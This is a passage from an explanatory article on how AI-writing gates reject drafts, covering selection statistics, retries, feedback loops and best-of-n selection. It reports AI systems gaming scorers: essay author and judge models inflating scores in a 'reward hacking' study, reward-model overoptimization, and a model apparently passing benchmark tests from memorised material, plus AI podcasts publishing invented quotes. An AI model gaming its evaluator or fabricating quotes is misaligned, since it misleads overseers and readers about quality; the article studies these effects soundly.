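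Universities have the same problem with entrance exams, because they see how admitted students do but not how rejected applicants would have done. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues point out in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (2016) that the success rate among admitted students will overstate the rate among all applicants if the selection works at all. They propose fitting a curve that relates exam scores to success among admitted students, then using it repeatedly to fill in plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants. The method recovered the overall success rate in simulations, and was more accurate when more applicants were admitted and when the exam predicted success better.

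A publisher could do the same with scores above the pass mark, but it would have to assume the shape of the curve below the mark, where it has no verdicts to check against. It can get some by keeping its rejected drafts and reading a sample, unlike a university, which can't go back and admit rejected applicants to see how they do.

### When the tests were wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how many rejections can be due to flaws in the scorer. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a code change. The change must pass all of a set of automated tests that the model can't see, so each test is a veto criterion.

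OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

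In one problem, the model must make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which appears in the original programmers' solution but not in the description, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another problem, the original solution fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

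The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a model often failed, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best models were solving 80.9% at the time, so flawed problems could explain much of the remainder, but not all of it, because models also solved some of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it knew from the project's release notes about a parameter the tests required. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had seen the material in training.

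The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it couldn't show how many passes on the other 362 were undeserved. It led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on the benchmark and recommend SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI described a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, where the pass rate on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A publisher's rubric can go wrong in the same way, for instance by requiring a summary that the writing model was never told to include. The model would then seem much worse than it is. Counting the rejections caused by each criterion would help find such mistakes, because a faulty criterion would cause an unusually large number of rejections.

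### Selecting harder from the same drafts

A publisher can also raise the rejection rate on purpose, to get better articles from the same drafts. Taylor and Russell (1939) worked out how much this helps when employers use a test to choose staff. Their model needs the base rate (the share of all candidates who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share hired) and the test's validity (its correlation with performance). For a gate, the base rate is first-draft quality, the selection ratio is the pass rate, and validity is the correlation between scores and true quality. The model then gives outgoing quality:

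**outgoing quality = P(score above pass mark and quality above publishable standard) ÷ P(score above pass mark)**

These probabilities rest on the assumption that scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve and one tends to rise with the other. Suppose half of all drafts are publishable and validity is 0.50. Passing the better-scoring half gives an outgoing quality of 67%. Passing only the top-scoring tenth raises it to 84%, the figure Taylor and Russell give for hiring. The rejection rate rises from 50% to 90% even though the drafts are the same.

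A gate can raise the share of good drafts among those it accepts and still reject many good ones. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the documentation for some statistical software, gives an example in which 50% of candidates would succeed, the test's validity (its correlation with success) is 0.35, and 20% of candidates are selected. Of those selected, 70% succeed, but the test rejects 72% of the candidates who would have succeeded.

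A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee good output. In O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, if 5% of candidates are satisfactory and validity is 0.15, rejecting 95% of candidates raises the success rate among those accepted to just 9%.

The example gate looks optimistic by this model. It would need a validity of about 0.85 to pass 46% of drafts and reach 74% outgoing quality from a base rate of 40%. With a validity of 0.63, which is about what the LLM judge in the FrontierFinance study achieved with a rubric, outgoing quality would be about 63% at the same pass rate.

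Adding separate minimums also raises the rejection rate. In another example from *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, candidates must pass two tests, each with a 50% pass rate. If the tests were unrelated, 25% would pass both. With a correlation of 0.30 between them, 30% do. Adding a second such requirement to a gate would therefore raise its rejection rate from 50% to 70% without any change in the writing.

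In principle, a publisher could use the model to estimate q from the pass rate, the outgoing quality and the scorer's validity. But the publisher can't measure validity properly from published articles alone. Pfaffel and colleagues explain that the correlation within a selected group underestimates the correlation among all candidates, because the low scores are missing. The simplest remedy is again to read some of the rejected drafts.

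### Better drafts or better inspection?

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician whose ideas shaped quality control in manufacturing, would probably have objected to relying on a gate. In his 1982 book *Out of the Crisis*, he told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to build quality into the product instead. As Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* explains, a company that sorts good products from bad after making them pays once to make the bad ones and again to rework or scrap them.

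The example gate supports Deming's argument. If the writing model improves until 80% of its first drafts are publishable, the gate's outgoing quality rises from 74% to 94% and its rejection rate falls from 54% to 28%. To reach 94% without better drafts or more false rejects, the scorer would have to catch about 97% of bad drafts instead of 80%. The studies of LLM judges suggest that this would be difficult, but a clearer prompt or better source documents might improve the drafts quickly. Records of which criteria drafts fail can show where to start.

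But some processes can't be made good enough to skip inspection. Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* replies to Deming with an example from the semiconductor industry. Even when production of op amps, a common type of amplifier chip, is good, only 80% to 93% of the chips on a wafer may work. The manufacturer tests every chip, marks the failures and tests the rest again after packaging. Deming himself made an exception for work such as bank calculations, where he considered mistakes inevitable but intolerable.

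Like the chip maker, a publisher that rents a language model often can't remove the variation between drafts, though it can improve the prompt and the sources. Whether a gate is worthwhile then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 93% of 1,000 drafts are publishable. The example gate would stop 56 of the 70 bad drafts and reject about 140 good ones. If publishing a bad draft does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, as assumed earlier, the gate prevents 504 units of harm and causes about 140. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it prevents only 56 units, and the publisher would do better to publish everything.

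## What rejection rates have been reported in practice?

To interpret a reported rejection rate, a reader needs to know who or what did the judging and by what standard. The reader also needs to know whether the rate counts drafts, rounds or finished pieces, and whether a failure stopped publication.

### A failed test that didn't stop the launch

In December 2025 the Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app. The feature uses AI to produce a spoken news briefing, and listeners choose the topics, length and hosts. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’*, an article for the news site Semafor, that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal testing. Human testers passed or failed each script, and the newsroom recorded the result as "publishable" or not. Because no automated scorer was involved, the failure rate is close to a direct measure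 of first-draft quality.

The company pushed the failure rate up by telling testers to fail any script they had doubts about, because it wanted as full a list of problems as possible. If the testers failed every bad script and also a quarter of the good ones, between 21% and 43% of the scripts would have been publishable, although only 16% to 32% passed. The quarter is a guess, since Tani doesn't mention any check on the testers' verdicts.

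The failure rate also depends on the unit being judged, and testers passed or failed whole scripts. If a script covers four stories and a serious error in any of them fails it, serious errors in 25% of stories will fail 68% of scripts, and serious errors in 37% of stories will fail 84%. A publisher that judged each story separately would report a much lower failure rate for the same writing.

Tani gives only the range for the three rounds, so it isn't clear whether the scripts improved between them. The company wrote in its own review that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk." The product review team still recommended releasing the feature, with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

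Failing the test therefore blocked nothing, so the failure rate is a metric rather than a gate's rejection rate. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reported that staff had found misattributed and invented quotes in the podcasts less than 48 hours after the release. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. These reports confirm that serious faults reached listeners, but they don't show how often.

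The company defended the podcast as still in beta, a version released for testing. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson describes beta as a normal stage of development and says that products "get launched" only if they prove successful for customers. The newspaper planned to keep publishing the podcasts.

This defence is partly reasonable, because the tests were meant to find faults and listeners could expect some from the beta label. But the podcasts went to users of the newspaper's regular app, and labelling them as beta doesn't make an invented quote meet the newsroom's standard for publication. The spokesperson's statement also didn't specify what failure rate would have delayed the release.

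### Rounds, retries and finished pieces

*The Gate Rejected 125 Rounds This Week* (2026) and the following week's *The Gate Rejected 92 Rounds This Week* (2026) count rejected rounds instead. Both are from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website that critiques the wording of news stories and publishes weekly figures from its own gate. The site lists GLM-5.3 as its model and Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The last three rows below are calculated from its counts.

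| | Week to 20 September | Week to 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 354 | 234 |
| Rejected | 125 | 92 |
| Published | 37 | 12 |
| Neither | 192 | 130 |
| Rejected, as a share of all rounds | 35% | 39% |
| Rejected, as a share of rounds ending in rejection or publication | 77% | 88% |

A round is one trip through the gate, so a single article can account for several. An article that fails three times and then passes has a 75% rejection rate by rounds, even though it was eventually accepted. In the second week, one article about the US politician John Fetterman produced three of the 92 rejections. Each rewrite kept the previous headline error and added a new one. The week before, another article came back to the gate after seven minutes with its faulty headline unchanged.

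More than half of the rounds in each week ended in neither rejection nor publication, and the site doesn't itemise them. Leaving them out more than doubles the rejection rate. The rise from 35% to 39% may also be chance, because two weeks with the same underlying rate would often differ by 4 points even if every round were independent.

The judge's published notes give some idea of what the gate checks. Most concern headlines and labels. One of the site's rules apparently forbids making a part of speech the subject of a finding, and the judge objected to the phrase "a fight conducted entirely in verbs" in the summary of an article on Democratic politicians. It also sent back a headline that hid the story behind a metaphor, and a piece that treated a page count as stronger evidence than it was. The Stochastic Parrot also mentions "grounding failures", presumably claims that the sources don't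 support, but gives no count.

The site published only four notes each week, and it acknowledges that the four from the second week were not a random sample. The totals are self-reported, and the site does not compare any of the judge's verdicts with a human editor's. The totals therefore show how often Claude Opus 5 sent work back under the site's own rules, but not how many of the articles were publishable.

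Counting only final outcomes can make a rejection rate look much lower. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system that advised peer reviewers at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. Five linked LLMs read a review and the paper it discussed, then drafted suggestions, such as making a vague criticism more specific or checking a passage that already answered the reviewer's question.

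Automated tests, also run by LLMs, then checked whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to what the reviewer had written and followed the right format. If the feedback failed any test, the system started again and wrote new feedback. If that failed too, the reviewer received no feedback.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback. The system posted feedback on 18,946 and found that 2,692 needed none. The remaining 829 received none because their feedback failed the tests. The researchers report that over 96% of the generated feedback passed. The 829 failures are 3.7% of all selected reviews but 4.2% of the 19,775 that needed feedback, so they seem to have counted reviews that needed no feedback as passes.

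That makes little difference here, but the second attempt could matter a lot. If about 20% of first attempts failed and each second attempt had the same chance of failing, about 4% would fail twice. If the same reviews failed both times, the first-attempt failure rate could be as low as 4%. The published figures don't show which is closer.

The developers had also refined the system on 50 poor reviews from the previous year until its feedback on all of them passed the tests, so a high pass rate partly reflects that tuning. None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true, so a polite suggestion that sent a reviewer to the wrong passage could pass them all. A "critic" model checked accuracy earlier in the process.

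The experiment gives better evidence that the feedback was useful. Among reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. But no reviewer saw the 829 failures, so the experiment can't show whether the gate blocked worse advice than it let through.

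Amazon also regenerates product listings that fail its automated tests and tests the rest further, according to the company's account, republished in HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*. Sellers can accept or edit the text. A "pass rate" could therefore refer to first attempts, finished listings or sellers' acceptances, and the three could differ widely. If a vendor gives a percentage without saying which it means, the figure doesn't support a claim about quality.

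### What experts made of the passes

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, provide a rare look at the drafts an automated check passed. They ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's database of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier checked the attempted solutions, and human experts examined the ones it passed.

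The verifier passed solutions to 212 problems, and the experts could grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 were meaningfully correct, and the other 50 were valid answers to a misreading of the question.

Outgoing quality was therefore 31.5% counting every technically correct proof, and 6.5% counting only those that also answered the intended question. Most publishers would want the stricter standard, since an accurate article doesn't help readers if it answers a different question from the one they asked.

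If the other 488 problems count as rejections, the verifier's rejection rate was 70%. Good solutions were very rare, so this rate is less strict than it sounds. If all 488 rejected attempts were bad, the verifier's specificity was about 72%, because it also passed 187 bad attempts among those that experts could grade. Its specificity would be slightly lower if any of the 488 were good. Its sensitivity is unknown because the experts graded only the attempts that passed.

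Only five of the 13 successes were apparently new solutions that the system found on its own, and the other eight already had a solution in the literature. Feng and colleagues had counted one more as new, but reclassified it as a rediscovery a week after first posting their paper. They concluded that the solved problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as the system's success rate at proving things, because the 13 include existing solutions and nobody independently confirmed that all 700 problems were still open.

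OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 has no published rejection rate. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that 722 manuscripts don't necessarily mean 722 solved problems. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and a family can include several proofs of the same result. A rejection rate based on dividing 722 by 4,000, which gives 18%, would therefore be misleading.

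Even a correct count of solved problems wouldn't show how often the model failed. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The remaining problems could include wrong answers, abandoned attempts and correct results the company considered minor.

Some of the manuscripts come with a much stricter check, a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had been written in Lean, so OpenAI evidently didn't require a Lean proof for publication. OpenAI acknowledges that the manuscripts without one may contain errors. A Lean proof can't establish that a result is new or important.

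On 7 October, the company removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the original 722, but this is not an error rate, because some of the revisions only clarified conditions and mathematicians had barely begun to read the other manuscripts.

News reports disagree about whether anyone outside OpenAI has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them. International Business Times and Exame report that OpenAI consulted the group about the release but that the group has not endorsed the results. Even the group's approval would not replace a detailed review of each proof.

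It is also hard to check how many attempts each result took. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

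The table sets out what each figure counts.

| Case | Judge | Standard | Unit | Did failure block publication? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post podcasts | Human testers, told to fail doubtful scripts | Publishable by newsroom standards | Script | No | 68% to 84% failed |
| The Stochastic Parrot | Claude Opus 5 | The site's own rules | Round | Yes, the piece went back | 35% and 39% rejected |
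| ICLR 2025 feedback | LLM tests | Four checks, none of them for accuracy | Feedback on one review, after up to two attempts | Yes | About 4% withheld |
| Erdős problems: verifier | AI verifier | Apparently correct solution | Problem | Yes, experts didn't grade it | 70% rejected |
| Erdős problems: experts | Mathematicians | Correct answer to the intended question | Gradable solution that the verifier passed | Not counted among the 13 successes | 93.5% not upheld |
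| OpenAI manuscripts | OpenAI, with Lean checks for some | Significant enough to publish | Manuscript | A Lean proof was not required | No rejection rate |

The lowest failure rate in the three Washington Post rounds was 68%, close to the verifier's 70%. But the Post's testers were people who rejected anything doubtful, so the scripts they passed were probably sound, while most of the answers the verifier passed were wrong.

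Even with the same writing model and scorer, the unit counted can change how rejection rates rank. The example gate rejects 54% of single drafts. If it allowed one rewrite of each rejected draft, with the same chance of passing, only 29% of articles would remain unpublished. If it instead grouped the drafts into newsletters of three and rejected any newsletter with a failing draft, it would reject 90% of newsletters.

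Solving an open mathematics problem is also much harder than suggesting that a reviewer be more specific, so a low rejection rate for the suggestions doesn't mean that the ICLR system writes better than Google DeepMind's, or that its tests are easier to pass. To compare two gates fairly, a publisher would have to run the same drafts through both, count them the same way and check the results against the same editors' verdicts.

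## What happens when drafts are retried until they pass?

So far the example gate has scored each draft once. Many real gates allow more than one attempt. The software can discard a failed draft and request new ones from the model until one passes. It can return the draft with the scorer's complaints and score the revision. It can also request several drafts at the start and keep the one with the highest score. All of these methods raise the scores of published articles, but quality may rise by less, or fall.

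### Fresh drafts until one passes

Suppose the example publisher has 1,000 topics, half of them easy and half hard. The model writes a publishable draft 75% of the time on an easy topic and 5% of the time on a hard one, so 40% of first drafts are publishable, as before. On both kinds of topic, the gate passes 85% of publishable drafts and 20% of the others.

A draft on an easy topic then passes with probability 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.20, about 69%, and 93% of the drafts that pass are good. A draft on a hard topic passes with probability 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.20, about 23%, and only 18% of the drafts that pass are good. The results depend on first-draft quality in the same way as before, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for mathematical problems.

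The table shows what happens as the publisher allows more tries.

| Tries allowed per topic | Articles published | Good | Bad | Outgoing quality | Topics left unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 340 | 120 | 74% | 54% |
| 2 | 657 | 456 | 201 | 69% | 34% |
| 3 | 759 | 500 | 259 | 66% | 24% |
| 5 | 865 | 529 | 336 | 61% | 13% |
| 10 | 965 | 549 | 416 | 57% | 4% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 555 | 445 | 56% | 0% |

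After three tries, 97% of the easy topics have an article, so almost all later tries go to hard topics. Tries six to ten add 99 articles, and only 19 of those are good. With no limit on tries, every hard topic eventually gets an article, but 409 of the 500 are bad.

With unlimited retries, the final rejection rate falls to zero, although neither the writing model nor the scorer has improved. Counting every draft makes the system look worse, because the gate rejects 65% of them, up from 54% with one try per topic. An easy topic takes about 1.5 drafts on average and a hard one 4.3, for a total of 2,878 drafts across all topics.

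Outgoing quality falls only because topics differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance that a topic ends with a good article after at most N tries:

**chance of a good article = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

The chance that one draft passes is s, and the chance that it passes and is good is a. The chance of ending up with a good published article is therefore a/s, the share of passing drafts that are good, multiplied by the chance that at least one draft passes. If every topic had the same 40% chance of a publishable draft, a would be 0.34 and s would be 0.46. Retrying would then increase the number of published articles, and 74% of them would still be good.

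Unlimited retries produce 555 good articles, compared with 340 from a single try. They are also better than publishing every first draft, which gives 400 good articles and 600 bad ones. The best number of tries depends on how much harm a bad article does. If one bad article cancels out one good one, two tries are best, with a net gain of 255 articles, compared with 220 for one try and 110 for no limit. If a bad article does twice as much harm, one try is best. At the earlier ratio of nine to one, a pass mark of 0.75 does more harm than good even with a single try.

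These figures are calculated as if every new draft were an independent draw from the same model. But a model may make the same mistake each time it writes about a topic. If the scorer can't detect that mistake, the first draft containing it passes and is not retried.

### Evidence from programming

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested retries on short programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark, whose original tests served as the gate. A longer set of tests then showed which of the passing programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

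Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match its accuracy. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring instructions about naming variables.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as a gain of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries because the tasks fell into easy and hard groups, much like the topics in the example.

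The effect varied a lot between models, and was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models. The original tests never rejected a correct program, whereas an LLM judge would, and a program is easier to check than an article, so the numbers don't apply to prose, although the arithmetic behind them does.

Iyengar later found that, on the same benchmark, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. The results are compatible with the finding about weaker models because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to catch. A publisher that upgrades its writing model could therefore see outgoing quality rise while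 the gate's specificity falls.

Iyengar also found that the right pass mark depends on the number of attempts. In a test on software repairs, an LLM judged whether each repair worked. With one attempt per fault, submitting every repair fixed 32.5% of the faults, while discarding those the judge rated below 0.5 fixed only 25.1%. When the judge rejected a good repair, there was no second attempt to replace it. A strict threshold became worthwhile from about four attempts per fault.

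The example gate shows the same trade-off. At a pass mark of 0.90, it passes 48.5% of good drafts and 4.3% of bad ones. If those rates hold for easy and hard topics alike, allowing three tries per topic produces about 470 articles, 401 good and 69 bad. One try at 0.75 produces almost as many articles, but 120 of them are bad. The stricter gate needs about 2,400 drafts instead of 1,000, which may be worthwhile when drafts cost little to generate.

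### Scoring the same draft again

Scoring a draft again is different from generating a new one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly, which can make the verdict more reliable, from sampling new answers repeatedly, which is a search.

The rule for combining repeated scores also affects how many bad drafts pass. If the example gate scores each draft three times with independent errors, a majority vote cuts the share of bad drafts that pass from 20% to about 10%, as it would with three separate judges. If one pass out of three is enough, the share rises to 49%. A gate that lets the writing model resubmit an unchanged draft applies this one-pass rule, even if unintentionally.

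However, judges' errors are often not independent. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen LLM judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, it accepted slightly more (53.4% instead of 50.7%). Many of the wrong mathematical answers were persuasive, and a third of them fooled at least six of the eight judges.

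### Revising with the scorer's feedback

Revising a draft can work better than starting again because a revision keeps the good parts and fixes the faults. But the feedback covers only the faults the scorer detects. If a draft has a weak opening and an invented quotation, and the scorer flags only the opening, a revision that follows the feedback exactly will fix the opening and leave the invented quotation in place.

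Suppose the example gate returns all 540 rejected drafts for revision and every revised draft passes. Sixty of the 540 were already publishable. If those stay publishable, revision must make about 71% of the other 480 publishable to keep the publishable share of all passed drafts at 74%. If it makes only half of the 480 publishable, that share falls to 64%.

The best-known experiment on this kind of loop, reported in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now long out of date. It started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Two copies of the same model, given different instructions, acted as judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author rewrote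 the essay, and the judge scored the new version. The loop ran for five rounds, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4.

The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. Running every essay through all four gave 92 sequences of essays for each model. Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to apply the same rubric. Three of them rated each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

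With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. On the other three criteria, the human raters saw either no further improvement after the first round or a decline in later rounds.

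The gap was larger when the judge and author copies both saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays, it may still have existed. GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human ones, but by less, and the human scores were rising by the end.

The conversation shared by the author and judge seems to explain much of the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Pan and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing that conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that the author and judge exploited the same weaknesses because they were the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the separate copy had those weaknesses too. A publisher can cheaply have a fresh copy of the scorer, with no record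 of the earlier rounds, decide whether the last version passes.

### When revision helps

Later studies suggest that specific feedback matters more than the number of rounds. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for each problem.

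When the models had to find their own faults, most barely improved over five rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the models were told which checklist items they had failed, most of the large ones scored above 90% by the fifth round. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

The same checklist supplied both the feedback and the score, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Most of the checklists also came from reference answers, so a failed item could give away part of the answer. The experiment shows that large models can satisfy criteria once the criteria are named. If a gate returns its list of failed criteria, the next draft is likely to score high, whether or not the article has improved in any other way.

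*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) avoids this problem by using one rubric to guide revision and another to measure the result. After three rounds, drafts revised with a rubric had improved more on average than drafts revised without one. The starting drafts were deliberately poor, which left plenty of easy faults to fix.

The strongest evidence for revision comes from human readers. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that first searches for a rubric whose scores predict how often other researchers will cite a paper. One model then scores a paper by that rubric, and another rewrites the text without changing the experimental results. The system always works from the highest-scoring version so far. Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time. Human researchers had written the originals, so the system was not just repairing bad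 machine prose. However, the experts only chose between the two versions and did not judge whether either was publishable.

The quality of the feedback also matters. In *FeedEval* (2026), three education experts compared essays that a small model had revised using either good or poor feedback. They preferred the versions based on good feedback 70.3% of the time. The comparison didn't include the unrevised essays, so the poor feedback may have helped a little, done nothing or made the essays worse.

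Later rounds of feedback often help less than the first. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) tested models that list the weaknesses of research papers. One round of a judge's feedback improved a stronger model's output on almost every measure of quality, but further rounds brought smaller gains and could make the output worse. After one round, the weaknesses listed by the small model Llama 3 8B were more often valid, but it found fewer of those in the reference list, apparently because it polished its earlier points instead of looking for new ones. Repeated feedback can also make an article smoother but less complete.

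*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while targeted requests reliably changed the intended feature. Keeping only the revisions that a judge prefers can prevent some of this decline. In an example from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model revised its answer repeatedly without this check, and the ninth revision beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

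Some retry loops never end in rejection. *Writer-R1* (2026) lets a model revise a draft up to four times and accepts any version that scores at least 0.9. If none does, the system returns the highest-scoring draft. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, whose user expects an answer, but a publication gate with the same fallback would publish everything.

### Keeping the highest score

The third method, best-of-n, generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If that draft must still reach the pass mark, the final rejection rate is the same as with n retries, because the highest-scoring draft fails only when all n drafts fail. Outgoing quality can be higher, since this method doesn't stop at the first draft that passes.

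Suppose that, in the example, good and bad drafts have the same spread of scores on easy and hard topics. With five drafts per topic and a pass mark of 0.75, the gate again publishes 865 articles, but about 567 are good instead of 529, so outgoing quality is 65% instead of 61%. This takes 5,000 drafts, compared with about 2,300 when the gate stops at the first pass.

For best-of-n to work, the scorer has to tell better drafts from worse ones on the same topic. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top score, the choice is random and the chosen answer's quality averages about 0.74. The judge's scores could still correlate well with quality across many topics, because good answers to simple questions might be easy to tell from bad answers to hard ones.

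Choosing from more drafts puts more pressure on the score. Researchers often measure that pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here describes how far the chosen drafts differ, as a group, from the model's ordinary drafts. For best-of-n, the formula is:

**KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n**

The formula for the KL divergence comes from ranking all possible drafts by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of n drafts multiplies the probability of a draft at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen drafts, which is 0 for one draft, 0.81 for five and 3.6 for a hundred. The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can level off while the formula's value keeps rising, for instance when a model has only a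 few possible answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure to study how quality changes as n grows. Their scorers were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a larger reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled the pairs used to train the smaller scorers, then rated the answers those scorers chose.

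The gold score first rose with n and later fell, even as the smaller scorers' own ratings kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

**gold score = d × (α − β × d)**

The score starts at 0, the average for ordinary answers. The constant α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The score peaks when d is α ÷ (2β) and returns to 0 when d is twice that. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

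| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from selection but began to decline at about the same point.

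The study supports a general warning better than a specific limit on n. Its gold standard was a model, so the curve shows one reward model diverging from another. A publisher that picks from five drafts may also be far from the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law that includes the amount of training data. It fits their results closely, but they too used a model, with 70 billion parameters, instead of people. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the rise and fall with ordinary best-of-n, and reduces it by penalising unusual answers.

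In the example, outgoing quality doesn't fall as n grows. With unlimited drafts, the winner on every topic would score at least 0.95. In that band, 99.5% of drafts on easy topics and 79% on hard ones are good, so outgoing quality would approach 90%. Best-of-n does well here because the invented scores are most reliable in the highest band. Iyengar proves that the result always depends on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range, and real scorers can be least reliable there.

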